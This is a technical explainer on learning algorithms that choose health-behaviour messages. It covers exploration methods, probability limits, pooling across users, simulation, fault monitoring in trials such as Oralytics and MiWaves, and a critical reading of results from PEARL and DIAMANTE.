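The method also works with several types of message. The algorithm draws a value for each type and sends the one with the highest value. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes such a system. Its model gives each message type its own average effect but applies the same context weights to all of them. The context terms therefore cancel out when the algorithm compares two types, so it can learn which type works best overall but not which type suits which situation. To learn that, the model would need to let each type's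 effect vary with context.

Thompson sampling behaves oddly when a message does nothing. The chance of sending never settles, however much data arrive. Luck decides whether it ends up nearer 10% or 90%, so two runs of the same trial could treat people quite differently. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, deal with this in the algorithm for MiWaves, a trial of an app that helps 18- to 25-year-olds cut down on cannabis. They replace the yes-or-no test of whether a draw is above zero with a smooth curve:

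chance of sending = 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + 5*e*^(−21*g*))

where *g* is the drawn gain on a reward scale from 0 to 3, and the algorithm averages the curve over the posterior. With plenty of data and no effect, the chance settles at 30%. It reaches 50% at a gain of about 0.08 and is close to its maximum of 80% at 0.3. Oralytics uses a curve of the same type.

### Epsilon-greedy and upper-confidence methods

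Epsilon-greedy follows its best guess most of the time, say 80%, and chooses at random the other 20%, with even odds of sending or not. After 4 messages Owen's average gain is positive, so the chance of sending is 80% plus half of 20%, or 90%. After 16 messages the average is −0.125, so the chance drops to 10%.

That average is very weak evidence of harm, since its standard error is 0.5. On the next evening with a message, Owen has 2 drinks when the model expected 4.5, a gain of 2.5. His average rises just above zero, and epsilon-greedy jumps back to 90%. Thompson sampling goes from 41% to 52%.

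| Chance of sending | After 4 messages | After 16 | After 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 76% | 41% | 52% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Upper-confidence method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the best guess is right, epsilon-greedy is better for the user in the short run. If the message really saves Owen half a drink, after 4 messages epsilon-greedy withholds it on one evening in ten, so he drinks an average of 0.05 more drinks an evening than if he always got it. Thompson sampling withholds it on about one evening in four, which adds 0.12 drinks. But after 16 messages the best guess may well be wrong. If the message actually saves 0.3 drinks, Owen drinks an extra 0.27 an evening with epsilon-greedy and 0.18 with Thompson sampling. Epsilon-greedy also takes longer to discover the mistake. It sends the message on 10% of evenings, so collecting another 12 messages would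 take about 120 evenings, compared with about 29 for Thompson sampling, which sends it on 41%.

Thompson sampling explores less as evidence builds up, whereas epsilon-greedy still picks at random in 20% of decisions after a thousand evenings. But a clinician can grasp the epsilon-greedy rule in one sentence, and each message's chance of being picked is always one of two values. A team could shrink the 20% over time, but it would have to decide in advance how fast.

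Upper-confidence methods choose the action with the highest plausible value, which is its estimated value plus a margin for uncertainty, usually a multiple of the estimate's standard deviation. An action can therefore win because its estimate is high or because its estimate is uncertain, and trying it reduces the uncertainty. With a margin of one standard deviation, the message scores 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 after 4 messages and −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35 after 16. Silence scores 0 because the baseline is known, so the app sends the message every evening. If the average gain stayed at −0.125, the app would keep sending slightly counterproductive messages for most of a year, until it had sent about 260. The algorithm also never chooses at random, so there are no randomly chosen silent evenings to compare with the evenings when it sends a message.

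Gonzalez and colleagues say Thompson sampling is the most common choice in trials of digital programmes because of this randomness. They class both epsilon-greedy and upper-confidence methods as deterministic, but epsilon-greedy is deterministic only when it follows its best guess. Liao and colleagues list earlier health apps that used other methods. A stress-management app used an upper-confidence method, and a programme for people with diabetes used softmax, which gives options with higher estimates a higher chance of being chosen. In a weight-loss study, the algorithm chose at random for the first 10 decisions and followed its best guess for the remaining 14.

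### Why no chance may reach 0 or 1

If Owen's first 100 messages had an average gain of +1.0, Thompson sampling would put the chance of sending above 99.99%. Trials prevent this with a clipping rule, which raises any chance below a minimum to the minimum and lowers any chance above a maximum to the maximum. HeartSteps keeps the chance of a suggestion between 10% and 80%, and LowSalt4Life 2 lets it go up to 95%. Oralytics used limits of 10% and 90% in early simulations, and 20% and 80% in the trial.

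One reason for the limits is that people change. If the chance of a message fell to zero in December, the algorithm would never learn that the message would help after Owen changed jobs in February. Another is that researchers who want to know whether messages worked need evenings with and without a message in every context. Many of their methods also weight each outcome by one over the probability of the action taken, so an evening when a message was sent with a 1% chance would count a hundred times, and one unusual evening could distort the result. The limits also control the number of messages. *RoME* (Huch, Golbus and colleagues, 2023) sets bounds on the chance of sending nothing so that participants get enough messages to stay engaged but not so many that they tire of them.

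If the app can send a message with a probability of at most 80%, and that message reliably saves one drink, Owen has an average of 0.2 more drinks an evening than he would if the app always sent it, or about six more a month. This is partly for the benefit of later users. The LowSalt4Life 2 simulations and *RoME* both measure regret against the best policy that the limits permit, so their results leave out the loss caused by the limits themselves.

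### Updating at night or once a week

Textbook bandits update after every reward, but deployed systems usually update in batches. HeartSteps updates every night, and Oralytics every Sunday morning. MiWaves updates its weights daily, and its estimates of noise and of the differences between users weekly. Batching leaves time for late data to arrive and for staff to notice a faulty update before many decisions depend on it. It also reduces computation.

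Between updates, the estimated effect in each context stays fixed, but the chance of sending can still change from day to day because the context changes. After Owen's first 4 messages, his chance in a given context would stay at 76% for a week, however he responded. He would get about five messages that week, and if their average gain was −0.5, Sunday's update would lower the chance to 58%. A weekly delay matters little when each evening provides so little information, but the two months between updates in LowSalt4Life 2 are long enough for a person to tire of messages before the system can adjust.

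### Whose data to learn from

A team can learn a separate policy for each user, one policy for everyone, or something in between. The choice depends on how much data each user provides, how noisy the data are, and how much users differ.

| Programme | Decision points per person | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, second study | 450 over 90 days | Separate policies, with priors from the first study |
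| Oralytics | 140 over 70 days | One policy for all |
| MiWaves | 60 over 30 days | Partial pooling |
| LowSalt4Life 2 | About 2 to 4 a week | Partial pooling |

A separate policy for each user suits people who respond differently even in the same recorded context. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, give the example of caring responsibilities, which limit when someone can exercise but which phone sensors don't detect. However, each separate policy learns from only one person's data. After sixteen messages, Owen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.45 drinks, larger than many plausible effects. A single policy for all users has plenty of data but assumes that everyone responds in the same way.

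Partial pooling gives each user a weight made of two parts:

*β*ᵢ = *β*_pop + *u*ᵢ

Here *β*_pop is the average effect in the population and *u*ᵢ is user *i*'s deviation from it. This is a mixed-effects model. The variance of *u* controls how much the algorithm uses other users' data to estimate each user's effect. If it is 0, everyone gets the same policy, and if it is very large, each user's estimate depends on that user's data alone.

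Grace, another invented user of Owen's app, has had 40 messages with an average gain of −0.5. Owen has had only his first 4, with an average of +1.0. To pool partially, split the prior variance of 1 equally, with 0.5 for uncertainty about the population average and 0.5 for differences between people. Thompson sampling then gives these chances of sending:

| | Owen | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 76% | 7% |
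| Partial pooling | 68% | 8% |
| One policy for both | 12% | 12% |

Under a single policy, Grace's 40 messages far outweigh Owen's 4. Partial pooling changes his chance only slightly, because data from one other person provide little evidence about people in general. If the app had hundreds of users with an average gain of −0.5, Owen's chance under partial pooling would be 50% after 4 messages. It would rise to 89% after 16 if his average stayed at +1.0. A single policy would keep his chance near the minimum however well the messages worked for him.

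Teams rarely know the variance of *u* in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during the trial by finding the value that makes the rewards so far most probable. This method, called empirical Bayes, can be fragile. Ghosh and colleagues could not get the published IntelligentPooling code to run and built a version of the update designed to run unattended, although Tomkins and colleagues had used their version in a live pilot.

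The evidence that partial pooling beats one shared policy comes mostly from simulations, and the gains are often small. Ghosh and colleagues simulated MiWaves with 120 users per trial, using models of 42 people from an earlier study. When messages had almost no average effect and nobody tired of them, the average total reward per user was 128.5 with partial pooling and 127.8 with either one shared policy or a coin toss. When messages had a clear effect, the two learning methods had nearly identical results. Avoiding fatigue made a much larger difference. When every user tired quickly of messages that did almost nothing, the average reward was about 119.6 with both learning methods and 110.3 with the coin toss.

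Trella and colleagues used one policy for all Oralytics participants because individual brushing data were so noisy. After the trial, they checked this choice by running simulations again. Good brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared policy and 69.4 with separate policies, and both gave 43.0 seconds for the participant at the 25th percentile. The team concluded that pooling had been worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is hardly evidence for either design. Their simulation also assumed that a prompt could never make anyone brush less, so it left out the users a shared policy could harm most.

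Huch and colleagues' algorithm, RoME, splits the effect of a message into a shared part, a part for the user and a part for the time since that user joined, instead of relying on a single population average. This lets it track a message whose effect fades. It also links similar users, such as those who live in the same area or share characteristics, and penalises differences between their estimates. A flexible machine-learning model estimates the baseline, and a correction keeps the estimated effect unbiased if that model is wrong.

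When simulated users were all alike, RoME did no better than IntelligentPooling. When users differed and the baseline was complicated, RoME had lower regret than each competitor in at least 48 of 50 runs. Huch and colleagues also replayed data from 108 people in the Valentine study, a trial of activity messages during cardiac rehabilitation. They estimated that if RoME had chosen the messages, people would have taken 3.5% more steps, or about 140 more a day, than under the fixed randomisation the study used. On data from a study of medical interns, a much simpler action-centred bandit performed about as well as RoME.

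### Who loses from pooling

Tomkins and colleagues simulated an app that chose between an activity suggestion and a shorter message about sitting less. The users formed two groups of equal size. The activity suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other, and no algorithm knew who belonged to which group. A single policy shared by all users sent the suggestion 49% of the time to the first group and 46% to the second, which suited neither. Partial pooling sent it 59% and 36% of the time. The probability of sending it was kept between 10% and 80%, so even a perfect policy would have sent it 62.5% and 27.5% of the time.

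Smaller groups are worse off, even under partial pooling. After 4 messages, Owen has an average gain of +1.0. If half of all users truly gain one drink from each message and the other half lose half a drink, users differ a lot, so the estimated variance of *u* is large and his chance of a message is 81%. If only 5% of users are like him, the population looks nearly uniform, so the variance shrinks to about 0.11 and the algorithm treats his good evenings mostly as luck. His chance is then 18%, and he needs 16 messages with the same average to reach 50%. With his chance between 18% and 50%, the extra 12 messages would take three to ten weeks. A 30-day trial might well end first, and the average reward across all users would still look excellent.

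Linking similar users can help a minority if the links are based on the difference that matters. If Owen's group is made up of shift workers but the app links users by neighbourhood, the links will shift his messages towards those that suit the majority. Tomkins and colleagues prefer comparing each user only with the population average, since this leaves fewer settings to estimate from limited data. That is sensible for a trial of 30 or 40 people. A programme with thousands of users has enough data to look for groups, and more people in each small group would get unsuitable messages if it didn't.

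A policy can also widen the gap between groups even when both benefit. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports that, in a test on the timing of prescription messages, an unrestricted policy raised both groups' rewards, to 0.80 and 0.73, but increased the difference between them. Policies trained with a limit on that difference had a smaller gap and comparable overall performance. To set such a limit, a team must name the groups and record who belongs to them, which it can do for age or sex but not for an unrecorded trait such as Owen's.

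Another approach requires that people in similar contexts have similar chances of getting a message. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that, under this rule, the best policy can no longer switch abruptly from sending nothing to sending a message at the point where the effect turns positive. The rule protects people from arbitrary differences in treatment, but it could work against a minority. Owen and Grace may have identical contexts at 6 pm on a Tuesday and still need opposite decisions. Unless the context includes their past responses, the rule would push the app back towards one policy for both.

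## Testing before launch and watching the algorithm in use

A team can't try six algorithms on the same patients, so most comparisons between algorithms use simulated patients. The team writes a program that takes a context and an action and returns a reward based on how a person might respond. The team can then run a candidate algorithm through a whole trial on a computer and repeat that trial a hundred times under different assumptions about how people respond.

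### Building simulated patients

The Oralytics team built its simulated patients from ROBAS 2, an earlier study that sent no messages. In that study, 32 people used older versions of the toothbrush and app for 28 days. They did not brush in about 40% of the 1,792 possible sessions (two a day per person).

Trella and colleagues first fitted one model to all 32 people, but the simulated users were too alike and too steady from day to day. Fitting the same type of model to each person separately worked for some, but still made the erratic brushers too regular. The team then fitted three types of model to each person's data and kept the closest fit. All three first simulate whether the person brushes, then for how long.

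A model that describes brushing well can still mislead an algorithm that learns from it. For example, a user might brush on five evenings out of ten without messages, for 120 seconds each time. With messages, she might brush on two more evenings, for 60 seconds each. Her total would rise from 600 seconds to 720, but her average session would fall from 120 seconds to 103. An algorithm that estimated the length of completed sessions separately would estimate that messages make her brush less. The team therefore used some of its models only in the simulator.

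ROBAS 2 had no data on the effect of messages, so the team assumed that a message matters about as much as ordinary influences such as the time of day or the previous day's brushing. In some simulations the effect was the same for everyone, and in others it varied from person to person around that average. The team also simulated both stable brushing and brushing that drifted over time, stretching the trend from the four weeks of ROBAS 2 to cover a ten-week trial.

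The six candidates combined two reward models with three amounts of pooling. One model was linear, and the other had two stages to allow for the many missed sessions. Each simulated trial had 72 users, drawn with repeats from the 32, and four joined each week. The table shows the average brushing reward, in seconds, when brushing was stable and people responded differently to messages.

| Candidate | All users | User at the 25th percentile |
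|---|---|---|
| Linear, separate policies | 97.2 | 65.6 |
| Linear, groups of four | 99.8 | 68.0 |
| Linear, one shared policy | 101.3 | 69.8 |
| Two-stage, one shared policy | 100.8 | 69.4 |

The linear model with one shared policy came first on both measures in every version. Its lead over the two-stage model for the average user was always less than a second, about the size of the simulation's standard error. A better reason to choose the linear model is that it updates with an exact formula, whereas the two-stage model needs approximations that can become unstable when nobody is monitoring them.

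The 25th percentile picks out the users who brush least, although it is meant to protect those the algorithm serves worst. The algorithm leaves someone worse off if they brush for 100 seconds with messages but would brush for 110 without them, yet this measure would hardly reflect that loss. In a simulation, the team knows the best policy for each person, so it could also report whose results fall furthest short of what that policy would achieve.

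### What the earlier data could not show

ROBAS 2 included no messages, so its data would look the same whether a message added 20 seconds of brushing or took 5 away. The simulations could therefore rank algorithms on the assumption that messages work, but they could not show whether to send any. The data also could not show how quickly people tire of messages.

The simulated trials were also easier than a real one. The team gave the linear model the true amount of noise in the ROBAS 2 data, which a real algorithm would have to estimate. In early tests, the team used the same 32 people to build the simulator and to set the algorithm's starting estimates, and found that this left the algorithm little to learn. Splitting the group would avoid this, but would leave only 16 people for each purpose. ROBAS 2 also lacked a measure of app use, which later became one of the algorithm's four inputs.

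### Digital twins between trials

Data from each trial can improve the simulator for the next. In 2026, Gazi, Gao and colleagues proposed in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that teams do this routinely. In medicine, a digital twin is usually a model of one patient, updated with that patient's data, such as a model that helps an artificial pancreas set insulin doses. The proposed twin models a whole group instead, because a new trial rarely enrols the same people as the last one. Teams would use its simulations to design each trial and update it with the new data only after the trial ends.

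The method has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what is likely to influence what in the coming trial.
2. Gather the most relevant earlier data.
3. Find the mismatches between those data and the coming trial, and fill the gaps with expert estimates.
4. Build a basic simulator and check that its results are plausible.
5. Build variants in which the uncertain assumptions are different.

The walking app HeartSteps shows why the third step is difficult. Its first study recruited sedentary adults in Michigan, who wore a Jawbone tracker. The second recruited people with raised blood pressure in Seattle, after Jawbone trackers had become unavailable. Unlike the first, it also recorded app use. The planned third version is meant to improve how people feel about physical activity, which the earlier studies did not measure. The team infers those feelings from how active people were with and without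 prompts. It also builds variants in which people's behavior violates the algorithm's assumptions, and looks for an algorithm that copes with all of them.

Gazi and colleagues advise teams to keep data from people who drop out or lose interest, since the next trial will include such people and they may need a good algorithm most. They acknowledge that only the coming trial can truly validate a simulator, and by then it is too late to change the design. Their proposal largely formalises what the HeartSteps team was already doing. It includes worked examples but no comparison with programmes designed without a digital twin.

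### Why teams don't adjust the algorithm by hand

A bandit changes its choices during a trial, but it follows rules that the team set in advance. In the United States, trials funded by the National Institutes of Health must register their design, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. If staff rewrite the algorithm halfway through, other researchers can't tell which treatment the trial tested and can't repeat the trial.

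When staff make a change by hand, it also affects later data. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* describes a loop in which past data shape the algorithm's decisions, which affect what people do and therefore the data the algorithm learns from next. Suppose some Oralytics participants complain in week five, and staff halve everyone's evening prompts for a week. The algorithm then has fewer evening prompts to learn from. Because participants share one policy, this alters the prompts of people who join later, even if week five is deleted from the analysis.

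Staff can still fix faults that stop the system from following the protocol. If a situation calls for a different response, such as a message that suggests someone is in danger, the protocol needs a rule for it before launch.

### Fidelity and alarms

Fidelity is the degree to which people receive a treatment as its protocol describes. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) define algorithm fidelity as protecting participants and keeping the data fit for later analysis. An algorithm can meet both requirements and still send messages that don't help users.

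Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, sort faults into three levels:

- **Red** faults harm participants' experience or make the data less useful, for instance if someone gets far too many prompts or the database stops saving. Staff must fix them immediately.
- **Yellow** faults stop the algorithm from learning or from choosing with current data, while participants still receive a usable service. Staff get an alert but have more time.
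- **Green** faults need only a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.

These levels cover technical failures, not poor judgement. No alarm of this kind would have caught the misleading starting estimates in Oralytics.

In both Oralytics and MiWaves, the cannabis-use trial, software emailed staff when it detected a fault. Oralytics staff also checked a dashboard every day, and MiWaves staff got a daily summary of the past week's decisions. The Oralytics team built its monitoring in under two months and used a few broad checks, so staff spent more time tracing causes. The MiWaves team spent longer on the design and used more than 60 separate codes for yellow faults.

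The two trials also set different limits for too many and too few messages. Oralytics raised a red alert if someone was due a prompt at all 14 decision points in a week, or at none. The MiWaves limit was stricter, at more than 80% of the week's decision points with a message or more than 80% without, which is at least 12 messages out of 14 or at most two.

A stricter limit catches faults sooner but produces more false alarms. If each decision has a 50% chance of a message, about 1.3% of weeks will break the MiWaves limit by luck alone, and any other fixed chance makes that share higher. With 122 people in the trial for four full weeks each, we would expect at least six such weeks. Yet the team reports that the check never found a problem. Staff may have dismissed chance alerts, or the software may have applied a looser rule. A team can test an alarm before launch by running it on made-up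 data for a participant who gets 14 messages in a row.

### What participants get when something fails

A fallback is a substitute procedure that the team chooses in advance. Oralytics had three:

- If the phone could not get a new schedule, it used the last one it had saved.
- If the server could not build a schedule properly, it gave each decision point a 50% chance of a prompt.
- If data were missing or garbled, the algorithm stored them but did not learn from them.

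When the algorithm could not choose whether to send a message, MiWaves sent one with 50% probability. This choice was not tailored to the user, but analysts can still use the results because the probability is known. If an update failed, MiWaves kept the previous policy.

Trella and colleagues list the faults that triggered these fallbacks in Oralytics between October 2023 and February 2024. Software detected all of them automatically.

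| Fault | Dates | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's server down | 16–17 November, 24–25 January | 23, then 24 | Phones used their saved schedules |
| Algorithm could not read its database | 30 October, 17 November, 21 February | 1, 1 and 5 | Each decision had a 50% chance of a prompt |
| App-use data missing or unreadable | 25–30 November, 15–16 December | 1 each time | Algorithm did not learn from the affected data |

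The server failures affected 188 decision points, or 1.7% of the trial's total. During these failures, people who had recently opened the app still got prompts based on slightly out-of-date brushing data. One of the app-use faults appeared because more people had joined and the algorithm was requesting data too often from another part of the system, which stopped responding to the requests. The teams fixed the problem by making fewer requests. The small pilot could easily have missed this fault, but a test with 80 simulated phones might have found it.

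### Faults that the alarms missed

Early in the Oralytics trial, staff saw on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones ran before all of them were ready and sent some people blank ones, which produced no prompts. The fallbacks did not help, because the phones treated a blank schedule as a new one. The team fixed the fault on the next business day. An alarm that counted the prompts the algorithm had chosen would not have gone off, so a team also needs to check what reaches the phone.

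The monitoring papers class this fault as green because it arose outside the algorithm and the algorithm's team only had to document it, but for participants it was as bad as a red fault. A count of red faults can therefore miss serious problems. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues report no red faults in Oralytics, but an engineering error made the data of 7 of its 79 participants (9%) unusable.

### Time zones, mistaken identity and memory

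MiWaves ran from March to May 2024, with a morning and an evening decision for each person. On the first day, staff removed some people who had enrolled fraudulently but did not update the algorithm's list of participants. The list no longer matched the rest of the system, so the algorithm gave one person the decision meant for another. The teams corrected the lists and restarted the algorithm within a day.

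A second fault affected people who travelled. If someone changed time zone and missed a check-in, the system skipped its tasks for that decision point, and the algorithm then received duplicate or empty data for that person before an update. The teams traced the bad data to the skipped tasks. Because the fault affected fewer than 3% of decision points, they left it unfixed during the trial and excluded the affected data from updates. This was reasonable, but it meant the algorithm learned a little less from people who travelled and missed check-ins, who may respond differently from other users.

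The empty data had another effect, which the teams did fix. The person could still get messages, but in every later decision the algorithm used the wrong time of day, morning instead of evening or the reverse. Within two business days, the teams had added a label to the data that gave the correct time.

MiWaves also ran out of computer memory twice, which crashed the algorithm, its database and the program that controlled the whole system. One crash interrupted a daily update, so the algorithm restarted with its previous policy and updated successfully the next day. The coin-toss fallback ran on the control program, so it could not work while that program was down. Oralytics had an advantage here because its phones stored their own schedules. The MiWaves team added memory and a red alert for low memory, which went off once before the trial ended.

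### What a reviewer should ask to see

- A full description of the algorithm, dated before the first participant joined, with its inputs, reward, starting estimates, probability limits and update times. Trella and colleagues published one for Oralytics, but only in June 2024, when the trial was nearly over.
- Simulation results for the people the algorithm serves worst, including versions in which messages do nothing, do harm or quickly stop working.
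- The source of each assumed message effect, with its size in ordinary units such as seconds of brushing.
- The threshold for each alarm, the name of the person who responds, and proof from a test that the alarm goes off.
- What participants receive if the server, the sensor, the phone's connection or the control program fails.
- A log of faults that counts the people and decision points affected, based on what reached their phones.
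- Enough saved data to re-run any decision, including the context, the probability, the random seed and the version of the code.

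## Measuring whether personalised messages change behaviour

Even if an algorithm runs without faults and learns which messages its users respond to, those users may be no healthier. To find out whether the algorithm helps, a team has to compare its users with similar people who received something else. What the comparison group receives determines what the team can learn from the trial.

### What to compare the algorithm with

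Suppose a team tests Owen's app on 2,000 drinkers and divides them at random into four equal groups. Two months later, the groups have these averages:

| Group | Drinks a week |
|---|---|
| No messages | 20 |
| Random messages | 18 |
| Messages chosen by an expert's fixed rule | 17 |
| Messages chosen by a bandit | 16.5 |

Comparing the bandit with no messages measures the effect of the whole programme, which here is 3.5 fewer drinks a week. Comparing it with random messages measures the effect of learning, which is 1.5 fewer drinks, so the remaining reduction of 2 drinks comes from getting messages at all. Comparing it with the fixed rule measures the advantage of learning over expert choice, which is half a drink. A team that ran only the no-message and bandit groups could easily credit the algorithm with the full reduction of 3.5 drinks, although random messages would have achieved more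 than half of it.

Beating a poor fixed rule is weak evidence that a bandit works. The evidence is stronger if the bandit beats random messages and both groups get about the same number of messages, but that doesn't prove that personalisation works, because the bandit may have found one message that suits almost everybody. To test personalisation itself, the team would need a fifth group that always gets the message with the best average result.

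### Google's PEARL trial

Google included all four groups in PEARL, a trial with users of its Fitbit activity trackers (Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). A card in the Fitbit app invited people to join between February and June 2024. The trial enrolled 13,463 adults in the United States, aged 22 to 60, who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They took part for 60 days without pay.

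The 3,304 people in the control group got no messages from the study. Everyone kept Fitbit's ordinary notifications, which include reminders to be active, so the trial measured what the study's messages added. People in the other three groups got one study message a day from a shared library of about 155. Each message had one of six themes, based on COM-B, a model that explains behaviour by people's capability, opportunity and motivation. Messages arrived at 6 am or 3 pm, so there were 12 possible actions, each a combination of theme and time. Sending no message was not one of them, so the algorithm could not learn to leave some people alone.

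The three groups differed in how the app chose:

- **Random (3,337 people).** The app picked a theme and a time at random each day.
- **Fixed rule (3,419 people).** A survey at the start scored each theme from 1 to 5, with low scores for the biggest barriers to walking. The app sent each theme in proportion to 5 minus its score, so someone who scored 4 for ability and 2 for planning got three times as many planning messages. People who preferred one time of day got 70% of their messages then.
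- **Bandit (3,403 people).** Every night a model predicted the reward from each action, using facts such as age, survey answers, recent steps and the day of the week. An epsilon-greedy rule then chose between the best prediction and a random action. The team retrained the model weekly on the whole group's data.

The reward was the relative change in a person's steps:

*r* = (*y* − *y*₀)/*y*₀

Here *y* is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message, and *y*₀ is the person's average in the month before the study for the same type of day and time of message. Someone who usually walks 3,000 steps and walks 3,300 gives a reward of 0.1, while someone who usually walks 7,500 needs 750 extra steps to give the same reward. Each extra step therefore raised the reward most for people who usually walked least, whereas the trial's main outcome counted every step equally. The 24-hour windows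 could also overlap. If one message came at 3 pm on Monday and the next at 6 am on Tuesday, steps between 6 am and 3 pm on Tuesday counted towards both.

It is unclear how much the bandit explored. The team set *ε* at 0.7 or 0.8 and defined it as the probability of a random choice, so most of the bandit's messages would have been random. But the team also wrote that a lower *ε* means more exploration, in which case only 20% to 30% would have been. If the definition is right, the comparison with the random group understates what the algorithm could do.

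### PEARL's results

The team analysed 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled, although the published figure is 68%. Another 1,522 had withdrawn, and 1,511 had too little step data. Most of the remaining 2,719 presumably had trackers showing that they already walked at least 8,000 steps a day.

The table shows how much the change in daily steps since the month before the study differed between groups. The 95% intervals are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two groups' treatments worked equally well. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look good by luck, so the team adjusted its p-values upwards.

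| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 (95% interval) | p-value at month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random v control | +78 | +63 (−102 to 228) | 0.60, adjusted |
| Fixed rule v random | −20 | +12 (−148 to 172) | 0.88, adjusted |
| Bandit v random | +218 | +147 (−15 to 309) | 0.195, adjusted |
| Bandit v fixed rule | +238 | +135 (−25 to 295) | 0.195, adjusted |
| Bandit v control | +296 | +210 (46 to 374) | 0.012, not adjusted |

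Before the analysis, the team chose the first four comparisons, at month 2, as its main test, and none was statistically significant. The headline result, 210 more steps than the control group, was not one of the four, although the abstract of the 2026 paper presents it with them. If the team had included it as a fifth comparison, the same adjustment would have raised its p-value to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team posted the protocol, *Evaluating PEARL* (Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2024), in a public registry, but registered the trial with ClinicalTrials.gov only retrospectively.

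*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, a preprint by Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), gives the same estimates for month 2. The later version mistakenly gives the unadjusted p-value for bandit against random as 0.10, although the estimate and its standard error imply 0.076. It also drops the minus sign from the fixed rule's result in month 1.

At month 2, the bandit's 210-step lead over the control group consists of 63 steps from getting random messages and 147 from the bandit's choices. The month 1 result against random messages (p = 0.005) is fairly good evidence that the choices helped at first. By month 2, the data fit anything from no benefit from the choices to about 300 steps a day. The team planned the trial to detect a difference of 200 steps, but given the actual standard error, it could reliably detect only differences of about 230 or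 more. Detecting 147 would take nearly 5,000 analysed people in each group, compared with about 1,950 in this trial.

Walking 147 steps takes about a minute and a half at a brisk 100 steps a minute. Armento Lee and colleagues reasonably argue that a lasting gain of 200 to 300 steps could matter across a large population, but a 60-day trial can't show that the gain lasts.

Without a control group, the messages would have looked much more effective. The bandit group walked 676 more steps a day in month 1 than before the study, but the control group's daily steps also rose by 390. People in an exercise study may start walking more because they have volunteered for it, or because spring has arrived.

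### What PEARL's algorithm learned

The bandit sent 10% more ability messages and 7% more afternoon messages than the random group got. It favoured messages about planning and the benefits of exercise in the first week and later moved towards ability messages. Steps before the study, weight and age had the most influence on its model, which did not update any of them from day to day. The gain over random messages may therefore come mostly from learning what works for people in general, or for types of people, and less from matching a message to someone's day.

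The fixed rule did no better than chance. It sent many messages about physical opportunity, such as places to walk, because the survey suggested that people needed them. Users rated that theme lowest, and their comments suggested that the messages often called for pavements or stairs that weren't there. The trial shows that learning did as well as or better than a rule based on this survey, but it doesn't show that learning beats experts, because a different rule might have done better.

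In a survey at the end of the study, 37% of respondents in the bandit group rated the messages' customisation and relevance favourably, compared with 27% in the random group. But 11% of respondents in the control group also rated them favourably, and 49% of that group said they would recommend the messages to friends, even though they had received no study messages. Fewer than four in ten participants answered the survey. Ratings like these are therefore weak evidence that an app has personalised its messages.

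### DIAMANTE

DIAMANTE tested daily text messages for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Aguilera (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, reports on 168 people, of 195 recruited. The plan had been to recruit 276, but the pandemic slowed recruitment. About a quarter of the participants preferred Spanish, and more than a third came from public clinics in San Francisco. The trial lasted 24 weeks and had three groups:

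- 57 people got only a weekly question about their mood.
- 56 got that question and daily messages chosen at random.
- 55 got the question and daily messages chosen by a bandit that used Thompson sampling.

The bandit chose among five kinds of feedback on steps and four kinds of motivational message, with "no message" as an option in each set. It also chose one of four times of day.

In the bandit group, daily steps rose by an average of 3.6 each day (95% interval 2.45 to 4.78), which adds up to 606 steps, or 19%, over the trial. The total rise was 136 steps in the mood-question group and 59 in the random group. The paper's summary describes these two groups as having decreased rates of change, but their steps did increase, more slowly than the bandit group's. The bandit group's daily increase was 3.3 steps larger than the random group's (1.6 to 4.9), a difference of about 550 steps by the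 end.

That is much larger than anything in PEARL, but the groups did not start level. On the first day, people in the bandit group averaged 2,277 steps, compared with 3,471 in the random group and 3,701 in the mood-question group. The statistical model smooths out some of this difference:

| Group | Modelled steps at start | Modelled steps at end |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3,197 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 3,757 |
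| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 |

The bandit group finished only 46 steps ahead of the random group. Much of its gain came from catching up after a lower start, and people who start unusually low tend to move back towards the average without any help. The statistical model also lets people differ in their starting level but not in how fast they change, which usually makes intervals for the rate of change too narrow.

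The bandit group also got more messages, with feedback on 94% of days and a motivational message on 91%, compared with about 80% and 76% in the random group. The algorithm learned to send more messages, but a fixed rule of always sending them would have had the same effect. Phones counted the steps, so the extra messages may also have raised the counts by reminding people to carry their phones.

### REINFORCE and HeartSteps

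The REINFORCE trial tested whether text messages chosen by a learning algorithm help people take their medicine. The 2025 paper by Armento Lee and colleagues summarises the trial's design in a review of earlier trials. REINFORCE enrolled 60 people with poorly controlled diabetes for six months and compared daily messages with no messages. The algorithm varied five features of each text, including whether it was framed positively, mentioned loved ones or reported how many days that week the person had taken the medicine.

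Because REINFORCE had no random-message group, any difference in adherence combines the effect of being texted with the effect of the algorithm learning which messages to send. The trial could also detect only large differences. If the share of pills taken has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between people, then with 30 people in each group the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups extends about 15 points either side of the estimate.

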